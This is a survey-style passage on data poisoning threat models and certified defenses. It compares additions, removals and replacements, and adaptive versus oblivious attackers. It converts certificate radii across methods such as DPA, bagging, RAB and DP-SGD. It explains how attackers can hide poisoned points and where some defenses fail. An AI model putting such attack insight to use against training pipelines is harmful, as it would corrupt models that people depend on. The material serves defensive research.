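In learning theory, the clean examples are usually independent draws from some distribution, and the learner must find a rule that makes few errors on new draws. The attacker's budget is a share of the data. The table lists the main models.

| Model | What the attacker does | What the attacker sees first |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | Overwrites examples that chance selects, each with probability $\eta$ | The examples drawn so far |
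| Nasty noise | Chooses a share of about $\eta$ of the examples and overwrites them | The whole sample |
| Huber contamination | Mixes a share $\varepsilon$ of arbitrary points into the source | Nothing |
| Removal-only contamination | Takes away a share $\eta$ | Nothing or the whole sample, depending on the version |
| Total-variation contamination | Removes a share $\varepsilon$ of the source and adds as much elsewhere | Nothing |
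| Strong contamination | Usually the same as nasty noise | The whole sample |

Huber's model dates from 1964. Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985, and Kearns and Li developed its theory. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise in 2002.

Malicious noise behaves more like addition than replacement, even though the attacker overwrites examples. Those examples are picked at random, so the attacker can't target the informative ones. The learner in effect receives a slightly smaller clean sample plus the attacker's points.

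The term "strong contamination" can mislead, because *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) uses it for an attacker who sees the clean sample and then only adds points.

### Classification: usually a factor of two

With unlimited computing time, the kind of change makes little difference to classification. A learner can search a class of rules for the one that agrees with the most data, and its error is at most proportional to $\eta$ under both malicious and nasty noise. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the best error that a deterministic classifier can guarantee is typically $\eta/(1-\eta)$ under malicious noise and $2\eta$ under nasty noise. At a noise rate of $\eta = 10\%$, these errors are 11.1% and 20%.

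A single frequent input can explain both limits. Suppose 200 of 1,000 examples have the same input. A nasty attacker relabels 100 of them, so the learner sees 100 examples with each label. It can't tell which label is correct, so it may be wrong on an input that makes up 20% of the distribution. A malicious attacker controls 100 randomly chosen examples, which leaves 900 clean ones. It can use its 100 examples to match the correct labels only for an input that appears at most 100 times among the clean examples, or 11.1% of them.

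Larger gaps can appear when the learner has to be efficient, meaning that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Blanc and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the first, the learner must work for every distribution of inputs. They prove that an efficient learner with error $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise can be converted into one with error at most $1.01(\varepsilon(1-\eta)+\eta)$ under nasty noise at the same noise rate $\eta$. The main idea is that removing examples has the same effect as drawing examples from a different distribution, and the learner already works for every distribution.

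In the second setting the distribution is fixed, and the gap can be as large as one likes. The theorem assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography relies). For every constant $r$ there is then a class of rules and a rate $\eta$ such that, on uniformly distributed inputs,

- an efficient learner reaches high accuracy under malicious noise at rate $\eta$, but
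- no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate $\eta/r$.

In the construction, the labels of some inputs spell out an encoded key, and the labels of the others look random to anyone without the key. A malicious attacker can contradict a label in the key, but the learner then receives both versions, which shows that this part is unreliable. An error-correcting code lets the learner narrow the key down to a few candidates, which it tests on the remaining labels. A nasty attacker can change a label in the key without leaving evidence of the change. Each encoded key has so few ones that this attacker can turn them all into zeros, so the learner receives only zeros whatever the key was.

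These rules are artificial, and for one broad family of learners the gap is at most a factor of about two. The output of these learners doesn't change when somebody adds the same input twice, once with each label. An attacker who can only add points can therefore cancel a clean example by adding the same input with the opposite label, and then add a new example. Two additions have the same effect as one replacement, as they did for the majority rule, which belongs to this family if duplicates count.

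### A separation for the mean of a Gaussian

Robust statistics has a separation for a much more natural task, estimating the mean $\mu$ of a Gaussian in $n$ dimensions with unit variance in every direction. The attacker controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. With unlimited computing time, an estimator can achieve an error proportional to $\varepsilon$ whether the attacker only adds points or also removes them. The error is the total variation distance between the true and estimated Gaussians, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event.

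The difference appears for efficient estimators. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, study statistical query algorithms, which never look at individual points and only ask for approximate averages. Their theorem concerns total-variation contamination, where the attacker both adds and removes. For any $0 < c \le 1/2$ and large enough $n$, an algorithm of this type that achieves error

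$$O\bigl(\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)^{1/2-c}\bigr)$$

needs at least $2^{n^{\Omega(1)}}$ queries if the answers have a precision of $n^{-\Omega(\log(1/\varepsilon)^{c/2})}$. (The symbols $O$ and $\Omega$ hide constant factors.) The algorithm must therefore either ask exponentially many questions or get very precise answers, which are also expensive. Reaching an error of $O(\varepsilon)$ takes time of at least about $n^{\Omega(\log^{1/4}(1/\varepsilon))}$, which eventually exceeds every polynomial in $n$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

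If the attacker can only add points, the estimator in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* achieves $O(\varepsilon)$ error in polynomial time, even when the attacker sees the clean sample first. So the difference between adding and replacing points matters for statistical query algorithms.

The numerical difference is not large, though. An earlier efficient algorithm achieved an error of $O(\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)})$ against attackers who add and remove points. Ignoring constants, the extra factor $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ is about 2.1 when 1% of the data is corrupt and 3.7 when one point in a million is. The lower bound also covers only statistical query algorithms, although these include most known methods for the problem. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024) describes similar evidence for means with few nonzero coordinates,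 and notes that it also applies to algorithms based on low-degree polynomials. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (2024) proves hardness for several problems in robust statistics against another powerful family of algorithms.

The extra factor comes from the tails of the Gaussian. Along any one direction, clean points can lie about $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ standard deviations from the mean, so an attacker can hide planted points at that distance. If they make up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, they shift the average by $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. The estimator for additions examines many directions jointly, because a clean point is unlikely to be extreme in many of them. An attacker who can also remove points can probably hide better, by removing clean points until the variance and similar statistics look normal again.

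Defenders who filter their data face a related problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that their add-only estimator must discard no more than a share of about $\varepsilon/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ of the clean points. Discarding a share $\varepsilon$ would in effect be a removal attack, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### What no learner can restore

Additions were the dangerous change for the ordinary mean, but removals can be worse when the learner can be any procedure. In *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) consider estimating a whole distribution from samples, with no limit on computing time. They call a class of distributions learnable if a finite number of samples is enough for any desired accuracy. Every learnable class stays learnable after an attacker mixes in a share of arbitrary points, up to an error proportional to that share.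 However, some learnable classes stop being learnable when an attacker removes a share of the points.

The counterexample starts with a class of distributions that cannot be learned from any finite sample. It then adds to each distribution one value that occurs often and encodes which distribution it is, so a learner that sees this value can identify the distribution. If an attacker removes that value from the sample, the learner faces the original, unlearnable class.

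Against additions, the learner runs an ordinary learner on every suitably sized subset of the sample, at least one of which contains only clean points, and selects the best candidate. Like Antidote's certificates, this works only if all the clean points are still in the observed data, so it fails after a removal attack.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove that, in this setting, a class that stays learnable when an attacker removes points stays learnable when the attacker also adds them. Classification has no such separation between additions and removals, because choosing the best-fitting rule works against both.

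### Attackers who see the sample

Some of the models above differ in what the attacker knows as well as in which changes are allowed. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2021), in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, give an example where this knowledge matters. An algorithm reports whether the number of heads in a long series of fair coin tosses is divisible by 100. An attacker who sees the tosses can dictate the answer by changing at most 50 of them, while one who must choose a bias before the tosses can barely affect it.

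The remedy is to collect more tosses and run the algorithm on a random part of them. The attacker can still fix the total number of heads, but not the number in the random part. Blanc and colleagues proved that this works for every algorithm when the attacker adds points. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the proof to every kind of change. If an algorithm uses $n$ points and succeeds against an attacker who commits in advance, then running it on a random part of

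$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln d)^2}{\varepsilon^4}\right)$$

points succeeds almost as often against one who sees the sample. Here $d$ is the number of things that each point could become (two for removal, since a point either stays or goes), and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted difference in success.

This equivalence holds in principle, but for 1,000 points, $d = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about $5 \times 10^{15}$ points before the hidden constant. Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant cite *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023), which shows that when the attacker adds points, some versions of testing a Gaussian's mean need $n$ samples if the attacker commits in advance but at least about $n^{4/3}$ if the attacker sees the sample.

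The paper's example for removals is estimating how many of $m$ possible values a uniform distribution uses. This takes about $\sqrt{m}$ samples against an attacker who commits before seeing the sample and about $m$ against one who sees it first. With a million possible values, that is roughly a thousand samples versus a million. In a small sample, the evidence for the number of values comes mainly from repeats, and an attacker who sees the repeats can delete them.

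The equivalence can fail completely when a point can take infinitely many values. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) proves that some learnable classes of distributions are no longer learnable when the attacker sees the sample before adding points. Ben-David and colleagues' guarantee for additions therefore depends on the attacker committing before seeing the sample.

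Pointwise certificates avoid this question, because they already cover an all-knowing attacker.

### A bound on average loss

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, also use the word "certified", but for a guarantee about average performance. Their attacker sees $n$ clean points and adds $\varepsilon n$ more. They exclude modification because systems constantly collect new data, while an attacker would have to break into the system to change existing data. The defender discards every point outside a permitted region $F$, for example points too far from the center of their class, and trains a linear classifier on the rest.

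The bound rests on a short argument. Training picks the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest total loss, so the trained classifier can't have a higher loss on its training data than any other fixed $\theta$. The worst poison against a fixed $\theta$ puts all $\varepsilon n$ points at the permitted point where the loss is highest. With $C$ as the clean set, $\ell$ as the loss on one point and $L$ as the total loss, the quantity

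$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}L(\theta; C) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

is an upper bound for every $\theta$, and an algorithm searches for the $\theta$ that makes it smallest. The worst points it finds along the way form an actual attack, which often comes close to the bound.

Two approximations connect this number to performance on new data. The average loss on the clean training points must be close to the average loss on new inputs, and the filter must not discard clean points that matter much to the classifier.

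Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed a filter that knows the true class centers. Even when the attacker added poisoned points equal to 30% of the clean data (23% of the enlarged set), the upper bounds were 7% on handwritten 1s and 7s and 10% on Dogfish, and their attacks never pushed the test error above 4%. Film reviews were much easier to attack, because poison can be hidden in their many irrelevant features. Adding 3% raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

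A real defender has to estimate the class centers from data that may contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image tasks with up to 5% poison added. With 30%, the attacker could shift the estimated centers and raise the error on the 1s and 7s to 40%.

These results bound the overall error rate and give no pointwise certificate. An error bound of 7% allows 70 wrong decisions among 1,000 applicants, and an attacker targeting one applicant needs only one. The bound could hold even if a different attack could cause a wrong decision for each applicant. The formula also requires the clean set $C$, so it is more useful to a developer testing a defense on trusted data than to a defender who has only the observed set.

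### Attacks on one input and the Lethal Dose Conjecture

Other theoretical work considers attackers who aim at one test input. Gao and colleagues, whose experiments with handwritten digits compared additions, removals and replacements, asked when learning remains possible against such attackers. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) summarizes the main answer, which is that a defense is possible if the number of poisoned points grows more slowly than the training set.

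They also cite a provable attack that replaces only about $\sqrt{N}$ of $N$ training points, up to logarithmic factors. It applies when the attacker's goal has a non-negligible chance of happening without any attack. The two results are compatible if such inputs become rare as the training set grows.

The conjecture itself links poisoning to the amount of clean data that a task requires. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples with which some learner labels the input $x$ correctly with at least a fixed probability. The conjecture is that, for any learner and any training set of size $N$, an attacker can reduce the chance of a correct label to that of guessing with an expected

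$$\Theta\!\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)$$

changes, where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The attacker knows the distribution of clean data and can insert and remove points, and Wang and colleagues measure the attack by symmetric distance. They consider only learners that depend on the training labels in a sensible way, which rules out a learner that always gives the same answer.

They prove the relation in a few cases. In one, the inputs fall into $k$ known groups and the learner only has to learn each group's label. To classify an input, it needs about $k$ examples before it sees one from the same group. That group makes up $1/k$ of the $N$ training points, so the attacker has to alter only about $N/k$ of them, or about 5,000 with ten groups and 50,000 points. They also prove it for inputs that share no information, where the learner can only memorize, and for classes that follow Gaussian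 distributions.

A more general argument involves two possible data distributions that require different labels. If their total variation distance is $\delta$, a learner needs at least about $1/\delta$ clean examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make one look like the other by altering, on average, $\delta N$ of the $N$ points.

Wang and colleagues do not treat the kinds of change separately, but the argument extends to them. Suppose an input is labeled white 55% of the time in one source and 45% in the other, so that $\delta = 0.1$, and the training set has 100,000 such labels. To hide which source produced them, an attacker can add about 10,000 labels of the rarer color, remove about 10,000 of the more common one, or change about 5,000. The symmetric distance is about 10,000 in each case, so here the kinds of change again differ only in how they are counted.

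The same example shows a weakness in the conjecture. A learner needs about 164 clean labels to identify the more common color with 90% probability, so $N/n$ is about 610. The 10,000 changes are about 16 times that. With a split of 50.5% to 49.5%, the ratio rises to about 164. It keeps growing as the split approaches even, so no single constant bounds it, and the conjecture can't hold uniformly for tasks with very noisy labels.

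Where the conjecture holds, voting over separate parts of the data is optimal up to a constant factor. A defender can make about $N/n$ parts, each just large enough to train a useful model, and an attacker has to poison a fixed share of them. A better defense then requires a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by changing only the data augmentation in Deep Partition Aggregation, which doubled its certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on the traffic signs without lowering accuracy.

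## Comparing certificates across papers

If two threat models differ only in how they count changes, simple arithmetic can put their certificates on the same scale. There may be no conversion if they differ in what the attacker can do.

### Conversion rules

As before, an attack adds $a$ points to the starting set $T$ and removes $b$. A certificate for one perturbation set also holds for any set inside it, so each of these conversions has a short proof:

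- A radius of $\rho$ in symmetric distance covers $\lfloor \rho/2 \rfloor$ replacements, because $m$ replacements make $a = b \le m$ and therefore $a + b \le 2m$. The same holds for label flips, since each flip is a replacement.
- A radius of $r$ for $\max(a,b)$ covers $r$ replacements and also a symmetric distance of $r$, because neither $a$ nor $b$ can exceed $a + b$.
- A limit of $\varepsilon$ on each of $m$ changed points fits inside a dataset-wide limit of $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$, because $m$ squares of at most $\varepsilon^2$ add up to at most $m\varepsilon^2$.
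- A limit of $\varepsilon$ on each of $d$ features fits inside a Euclidean limit of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ on the whole point, by the same sum.

To show that a conversion fails, one learner is enough:

- A fixed-size replacement certificate does not by itself cover additions or removals. A learner that returns white for exactly ten points and black for any other number withstands every replacement, but no addition or removal.
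- A removal certificate does not cover additions to the same starting set, as the nearest-neighbor learner showed.
- Separate certificates for additions and removals do not cover a mixture. Suppose a learner returns white if its training set contains all of a fixed list or nothing outside that list, and black otherwise. Starting from the list itself, it withstands any number of additions or any number of removals, but not one replacement.
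- A label-flip certificate does not cover features. A learner that ignores labels and returns black if any training image is completely dark withstands every flip, but one altered image can change its output.

A converted radius is only a lower bound, and the method's own formula may give more. For bagging, the theorem of Jia and colleagues requires the lead to exceed

$$1 - 2\Bigl(1-\frac{b}{n}\Bigr)^{k} + \Bigl(1+\frac{a-b}{n}\Bigr)^{k}.$$

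For a fixed total $a+b$, this is largest when every change is an addition, so bagging's radius in symmetric distance equals its radius for additions. In the earlier example with a lead of 0.5, that radius is 243. Halving it gives 121 replacements, while the formula with $a=b$ gives 172.

By the norm rule, a dataset-wide radius $D$ covers $m$ images that each move by $\varepsilon$ as long as $m \le (D/\varepsilon)^2$. RAB's largest reported certificate, a total distance of 2, covers four images that each move by 1, or 1,600 that each move by 0.05. A certificate for $m$ changed images does not in general cover a dataset-wide budget, because an attacker could alter more than $m$ images within that budget.

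### How a privacy guarantee becomes a poisoning certificate

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result of randomized training. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if, for every two neighboring training sets $T$ and $T'$ and every set $S$ of models,

$$\Pr[M(T)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(T')\in S] + \delta .$$

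(This $\varepsilon$ measures the loss of privacy and has nothing to do with the size of a change to an image.)

Now let $S$ be the set of models that give $x$ a particular label. Suppose a model trained on $T$ gives $x$ the leading label with probability $p_1$ and the runner-up with probability $p_2$. When the model is trained on a neighboring set, the leading label's probability is at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(p_1-\delta)$ and the runner-up's is at most $e^{\varepsilon}p_2+\delta$. If the first bound is larger than the second, the most likely label stays the same.

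To cover $r$ changes, the defender needs a guarantee for training sets that are $r$ steps apart, which the field calls group privacy. When $\delta = 0$, each step multiplies the probabilities by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so $r$ steps multiply them by at most $e^{r\varepsilon}$, and the prediction is safe if

$$r < \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

With $p_1 = 0.9$, $p_2 = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the certified radius is 10.

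The type of change counted in the radius of 10 depends on the definition of "neighboring" datasets. Under the add-or-remove definition, two datasets are neighbors if one is the other plus a single record, which hides whether a person took part. The radius is then a symmetric distance and covers 5 replacements. Under the replace-one definition, neighbors have the same size and differ in one record, which hides what a person contributed. The radius then covers 10 replacements, but the certificate guarantees nothing if the size of the dataset changes.

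The usual way to train a neural network privately is DP-SGD. At each step, it includes each training point in the batch with probability $q$, computes the points' gradients and shortens any longer than $C$ to length $C$. It then sums the gradients, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma C$ and updates the model. Adding or removing one point changes the sum by at most $C$. Replacing a point can change it by as much as $2C$, because the old and new gradients may point in opposite directions.

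Both definitions treat the two training sets symmetrically, so the defender can start from either the clean set or the observed one.

### Two accounts of private training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) say in *Enhancing the Antidote* that they were the first to use differential privacy to certify individual predictions. Their method is unrelated to the decision-tree tool Antidote. They trained 500 or 1,000 models with DP-SGD and either counted the models' votes or averaged their scores. Averaging gave larger radii than voting for very confident predictions, but smaller radii for moderately confident ones.

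One paper defines the radius as a symmetric distance, but also describes it as the smallest number of operations that turns one dataset into the other, and lists modifications among the possible operations. These descriptions conflict because modifying a point is one operation but produces a symmetric distance of two. Under the formal definition, a radius of 80 covers 40 modified points.

A more serious problem is that the proof doesn't account for batches that contain several changed points. To cover $r$ changes, Liu and colleagues take the privacy formula for one change and replace the sampling rate $q$ with $1-(1-q)^r$, the probability that a batch contains at least one of the $r$ points. But several of these points in one batch can together move the sum of gradients by several times $C$. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) point out this omission in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor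 Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*.

If every batch contains the whole dataset, then $q = 1$ and $1-(1-q)^r = 1$ for every $r$, so the formula wrongly gives a thousand poisoned points the same effect as one.

The error is much smaller in Liu and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, which used $\sigma = 3$ and batches of about 128 from 60,000 images. For the same noise and batch size, Saxena and colleagues observe that a DP-SGD step behaves almost like one that uses all the data and adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma/q$. Under this approximation, $r$ additions and removals should count as $r$, but the faulty formula gives only $(1-(1-q)^r)/q$. Correcting the count reduces a claimed radius of 80 to about 73, one of 200 to about 162 and one of 500 to about 307.

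Saxena and colleagues replace the single pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ with a privacy profile $\delta(\varepsilon)$, which gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for each $\varepsilon$. Their condition for a certificate is

$$\max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) + \max_{\varepsilon} e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) > 1 .$$

The first term is a lower bound on the leading label's probability after the attack. The second is a lower bound on the probability that the label is not the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the leading label must still be more probable than the runner-up.

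The DP-SGD analysis checks this condition for every way of dividing $R$ changes into additions and removals, which makes $R+1$ cases. Checking the cases separately gives stronger certificates than using one profile for all of them. A replacement counts as one addition and one removal, so it uses two of the $R$ changes.

The new analysis also covers Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), treated as a random procedure that picks one of the $N$ parts and trains a model on it. If an attack changes $R$ parts, the condition becomes $p_1 - p_2 > 2R/N$, which is essentially Levine and Feizi's original rule. The analysis can also include noise on the test input, which protects against a trigger. For example, with 100 parts, a vote of 75% to 25%, noise of $\sigma = 0.5$ and a trigger that moves the test image by at most 0.2, the condition at $\varepsilon = 0$ alone allows 10 changed parts, compared with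 24 without a trigger.

Their theorem for DPA uses a different unit. It counts a deletion, an insertion or a substitution as one change, and assumes that each change affects only one part. But under Levine and Feizi's hashing, replacing a point can affect two parts, as Rose and Oprea also note. The theorem therefore holds for $R$ additions and removals but covers only about $R/2$ arbitrary substitutions.

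### The methods side by side

The table covers the main methods from the earlier sections and private training. "Either" means the threat model is symmetric, so the starting set can be the clean one or the observed one. "Given" means a learner that someone might use even if they didn't need a certificate.

| Method | Permitted change | Unit of the budget | Starting set | Learner | Proof | Quantity reported |
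|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote; Li and colleagues' nearest-neighbor checks | Removal | Points | Observed | Given | Certain | Share of predictions certified, right or wrong |
| Antidote-P | Addition, removal, label flips | Share of the data, one limit per kind | Observed | Given | Certain | Share of predictions certified, right or wrong |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues; SS-DPA | Label flips | Flips | Either | Purpose-built | Certain | Certified accuracy |
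| DPA, Finite Aggregation, Run-Off Election | Addition and removal | Symmetric distance | Either | Purpose-built | Certain | Certified accuracy |
| Bagging | Addition, removal, modification | Larger of points added and points removed | Either | Purpose-built | High probability | Certified accuracy |
| RAB | Feature changes to any number of points | Total distance | Either | Purpose-built | High probability | Certified accuracy |
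| BagFlip | A few features or labels in some points | Points, for a fixed number of changed features | Either | Purpose-built | High probability | Certified accuracy |
| Rose and Oprea | Limited changes to some points and to the test input | Four separate limits | Either | Purpose-built | High probability | Robustness region, certified accuracy |
| Abstract Gradient Training | Removal, limited changes, replacement | Points and size of change | Observed for past additions; either for modifications | Given, sometimes with clipping | Certain | Certified accuracy or a bound on error |
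| Mixed-integer method | Limited changes, label flips, replacement | Points and size of change | Either | Given, one seed and order | Certain | Accuracy under the worst single attack |
| DP-SGD certificates (Liu and colleagues; Saxena and colleagues) | Addition and removal | Symmetric distance | Either | Purpose-built | High probability, if the privacy analysis is right | Certified accuracy |

Rose and Oprea include a smaller table in their appendix, which describes four earlier methods in terms of their own four limits. It needs some care:

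- For bagging, the table lists only modifications, and calls the new certificate identical to the old one. The radii do agree, but a radius of 172 in Jia and colleagues' general theorem also covers, for example, 172 additions, which the newer framework excludes.
- For label flips, the table describes the new certificate as tight. To use it, however, the defender has to estimate the votes from an ensemble. Rosenfeld and colleagues' formula is looser but avoids this.
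- BagFlip treats the label as one more feature and has a single limit for both. An attacker who can change three features and the label therefore needs a BagFlip limit of four.
- RAB's dataset-wide budget does not fit the four limits, as Rose and Oprea acknowledge.

### BagFlip, bagging and RAB

BagFlip and plain bagging both measure their radius in changed points, so their radii can be compared directly if the attacker can change only a few features per point. Bagging's radius covers these changes because each one amounts to replacing the point. The comparison is not valid for an attacker who overwrites whole images, because a BagFlip certificate for one changed pixel may fail when two pixels change.

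Comparing BagFlip with RAB requires converting pixel counts to distances. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing $s$ pixels in each of $m$ images moves the training set a total distance of at most $\sqrt{sm}$. With noise of $\sigma = 1$ and 99% of a two-class vote, RAB covers a distance of 2.33, which is enough for one changed pixel in each of five images. Changing one pixel in 1% of the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s could move the training set up to 11.4. This comparison puts RAB at a disadvantage because its certificate also covers faint changes to every pixel of every image, which BagFlip's does not.

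Rose and Oprea convert units when they compare their own method with RAB. They give RAB a budget of $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$, or slightly more when the test image also changes. This conversion is fair for an attacker who can change $m$ images by $\varepsilon$ each, since that attacker can reach a total distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{m}$.

But would their method still win against the attacker RAB was designed for? Suppose the attacker can spread a total distance of $D$ over all $n$ images in any way, and each model trains on $k$ random images with Gaussian noise. The squared distance between the clean and altered samples is then $kD^2/n$ on average. Because the share of votes that can change grows more and more slowly with the squared distance, that share is at most

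$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{k/n}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 .$$

The sampled ensemble withstands a total distance of about 4.4 with 13,007 images, samples of 100, $\sigma = 0.5$ and an 80% majority in a two-class vote. RAB withstands 0.42 with the same majority. Its models train on all the images and may well agree more often, but even a 99% majority would raise that distance only to 1.16. Converting in the opposite direction therefore still favors sampling.

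### Private training against bagging and DPA

Liu and colleagues report that their method more than doubles the number of poisoned examples earlier certificates could cover. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it has a certified accuracy of 52.2% at a radius of 80, while the best of the earlier methods reaches 27.2%. They don't describe converting units for the comparison.

The comparison with DPA needs no conversion, because both methods measure the radius in symmetric distance. Counting replacements would halve both radii and leave their order unchanged. Correcting the privacy analysis moves the 52.2% from a radius of 80 to about 73, but the gap there is so large that the ranking probably stays the same.

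The correction is bigger at larger radii, so the claim that the range more than doubles is less secure there. For photographs, one of the two networks used much weaker noise ($\sigma = 0.2$). The approximation does not apply to that network, and the size of the correction is unclear.

Bagging is different because its general theorem covers up to $r$ additions together with up to $r$ removals. If Liu and colleagues plotted that radius on an axis of symmetric distance, they understated bagging's robustness by an amount that depends on the vote. With a lead of 0.5, correcting this should raise bagging's radius from 172 to 243, or by 41%. With a lead of 0.8 the radius should rise by about 16%, and for a nearly unanimous vote hardly at all.

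This matters most for typical predictions. On Fashion-MNIST, the reported advantage over bagging is 56% for the median radius and 130% for the largest. If the median prediction has a lead of 0.5 under bagging, converting the units reduces the 56% advantage to about 11%, and correcting the privacy analysis could remove the rest. With a lead of 0.8, the conversion would leave about 35% before that correction. The conversion barely affects the 130% advantage, because the predictions with the largest radii are nearly unanimous.

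The same comparison includes an earlier privacy-based method by Ma, Zhu and Hsu, which bounds average accuracy after one attack on the training set. Liu and colleagues' method is measured by certified accuracy, which is stricter, so plotting the two measures together puts their method at a disadvantage.

Saxena and colleagues compare DP-SGD with DPA on digits and photographs, starting both methods from the same pretrained network. Both methods count each addition or removal as one change, so their certificates need no conversion. Under the Gaussian approximation, after eight passes through 60,000 images, DP-SGD withstands about 29 changes when a two-class prediction has 90% of the vote and about 53 when it has 99%. DPA with 100 parts withstands 40 and 49, so DP-SGD is ahead only when its models agree almost completely. With the same vote shares, DPA with 200 parts would be ahead in both cases.

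These figures don't account for sampling error in DP-SGD's votes, and the two methods may not produce equally confident votes on the same image. Neither certificate covers poison in the pretraining data.

### One common threat model or several fitted ones

Certificates would be much easier to compare if every paper used the same threat model. Symmetric distance is the obvious candidate, since it covers additions, removals and replacements, and many voting methods already use it. A common threat model would also stop researchers from choosing the attacker their own method handles best.

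However, it would hide differences between defenses. SS-DPA with 1,000 parts has a median radius of 392 label flips on CIFAR-10 but a radius of zero for arbitrary changes. The zero alone would be of little use to someone who collects trustworthy images and buys labels from strangers. In the earlier example, a defender who uses bagging and fears only past additions could claim only 243 points instead of 414.

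A threat model fitted to the data source can also lead to a better defense. For example, DPA could defend against an attacker who buys lapsed domains by hashing each image's web address instead of its pixels. A swapped image would then affect one part instead of two, which would double the radius for swapped images for the same votes. If DPA hashed only the domain name, every image from a domain would go to the same part, so an attacker who buys $r$ domains could affect at most $r$ votes, however many images those domains host.

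However, a fitted certificate fails if the defender has misjudged the source. Domain-based hashing gives little protection against someone who can cheaply register thousands of new domains and get them into the dataset. Time-based budgets are similarly weak when dates are unreliable.

It is probably best to standardize what papers report and let each paper choose its threat model. A paper can start with the certificate that fits its intended use, then add the radii for additions alone, removals alone, replacements and symmetric distance, with a zero where the method has no guarantee. For bagging, all four radii can be computed from the same votes without further training. For DPA, the first three can be derived from the symmetric-distance radius. The robustness region that Rose and Oprea propose is a good way to report limited modifications, but it would need to be extended to cover additions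 and removals.

### What a paper has to state

To make its certificate comparable with others, a paper should state:

- which changes the attacker may make, and whether the certificate covers mixtures of them;
- what a replaced point and a label flip cost, and whether the reported number is the largest safe budget or the smallest unsafe one;
- the size of the training set, and whether any percentage refers to the clean set or the observed set;
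- which of these sets the certificate starts from;
- whether the data form a set, a multiset or a list, and what decides a point's batch or part;
- which stages the certificate covers, including pretraining, feature extraction, the choice of settings and the test input;
- which learner the proof is about, and how accurate it is without an attack;
- whether the proof is certain or holds with some probability, and whether that probability applies to one prediction or the whole test set;
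- whether the result counts certified predictions, correct certified predictions or accuracy under one attack.

With DPA on CIFAR-10 using 50 parts, at least half of the test images are correctly classified and keep their label under any mixture of up to nine additions and removals among 50,000 training images. This covers up to four replaced images, or up to nine label flips because the hash uses only the pixels. The guarantee holds with certainty, whether the starting training set is the clean one or the observed one. The order of the training set does not matter, and the random seeds are fixed. The guarantee applies to the vote of 50 networks, which is 70.2% accurate without an attack.
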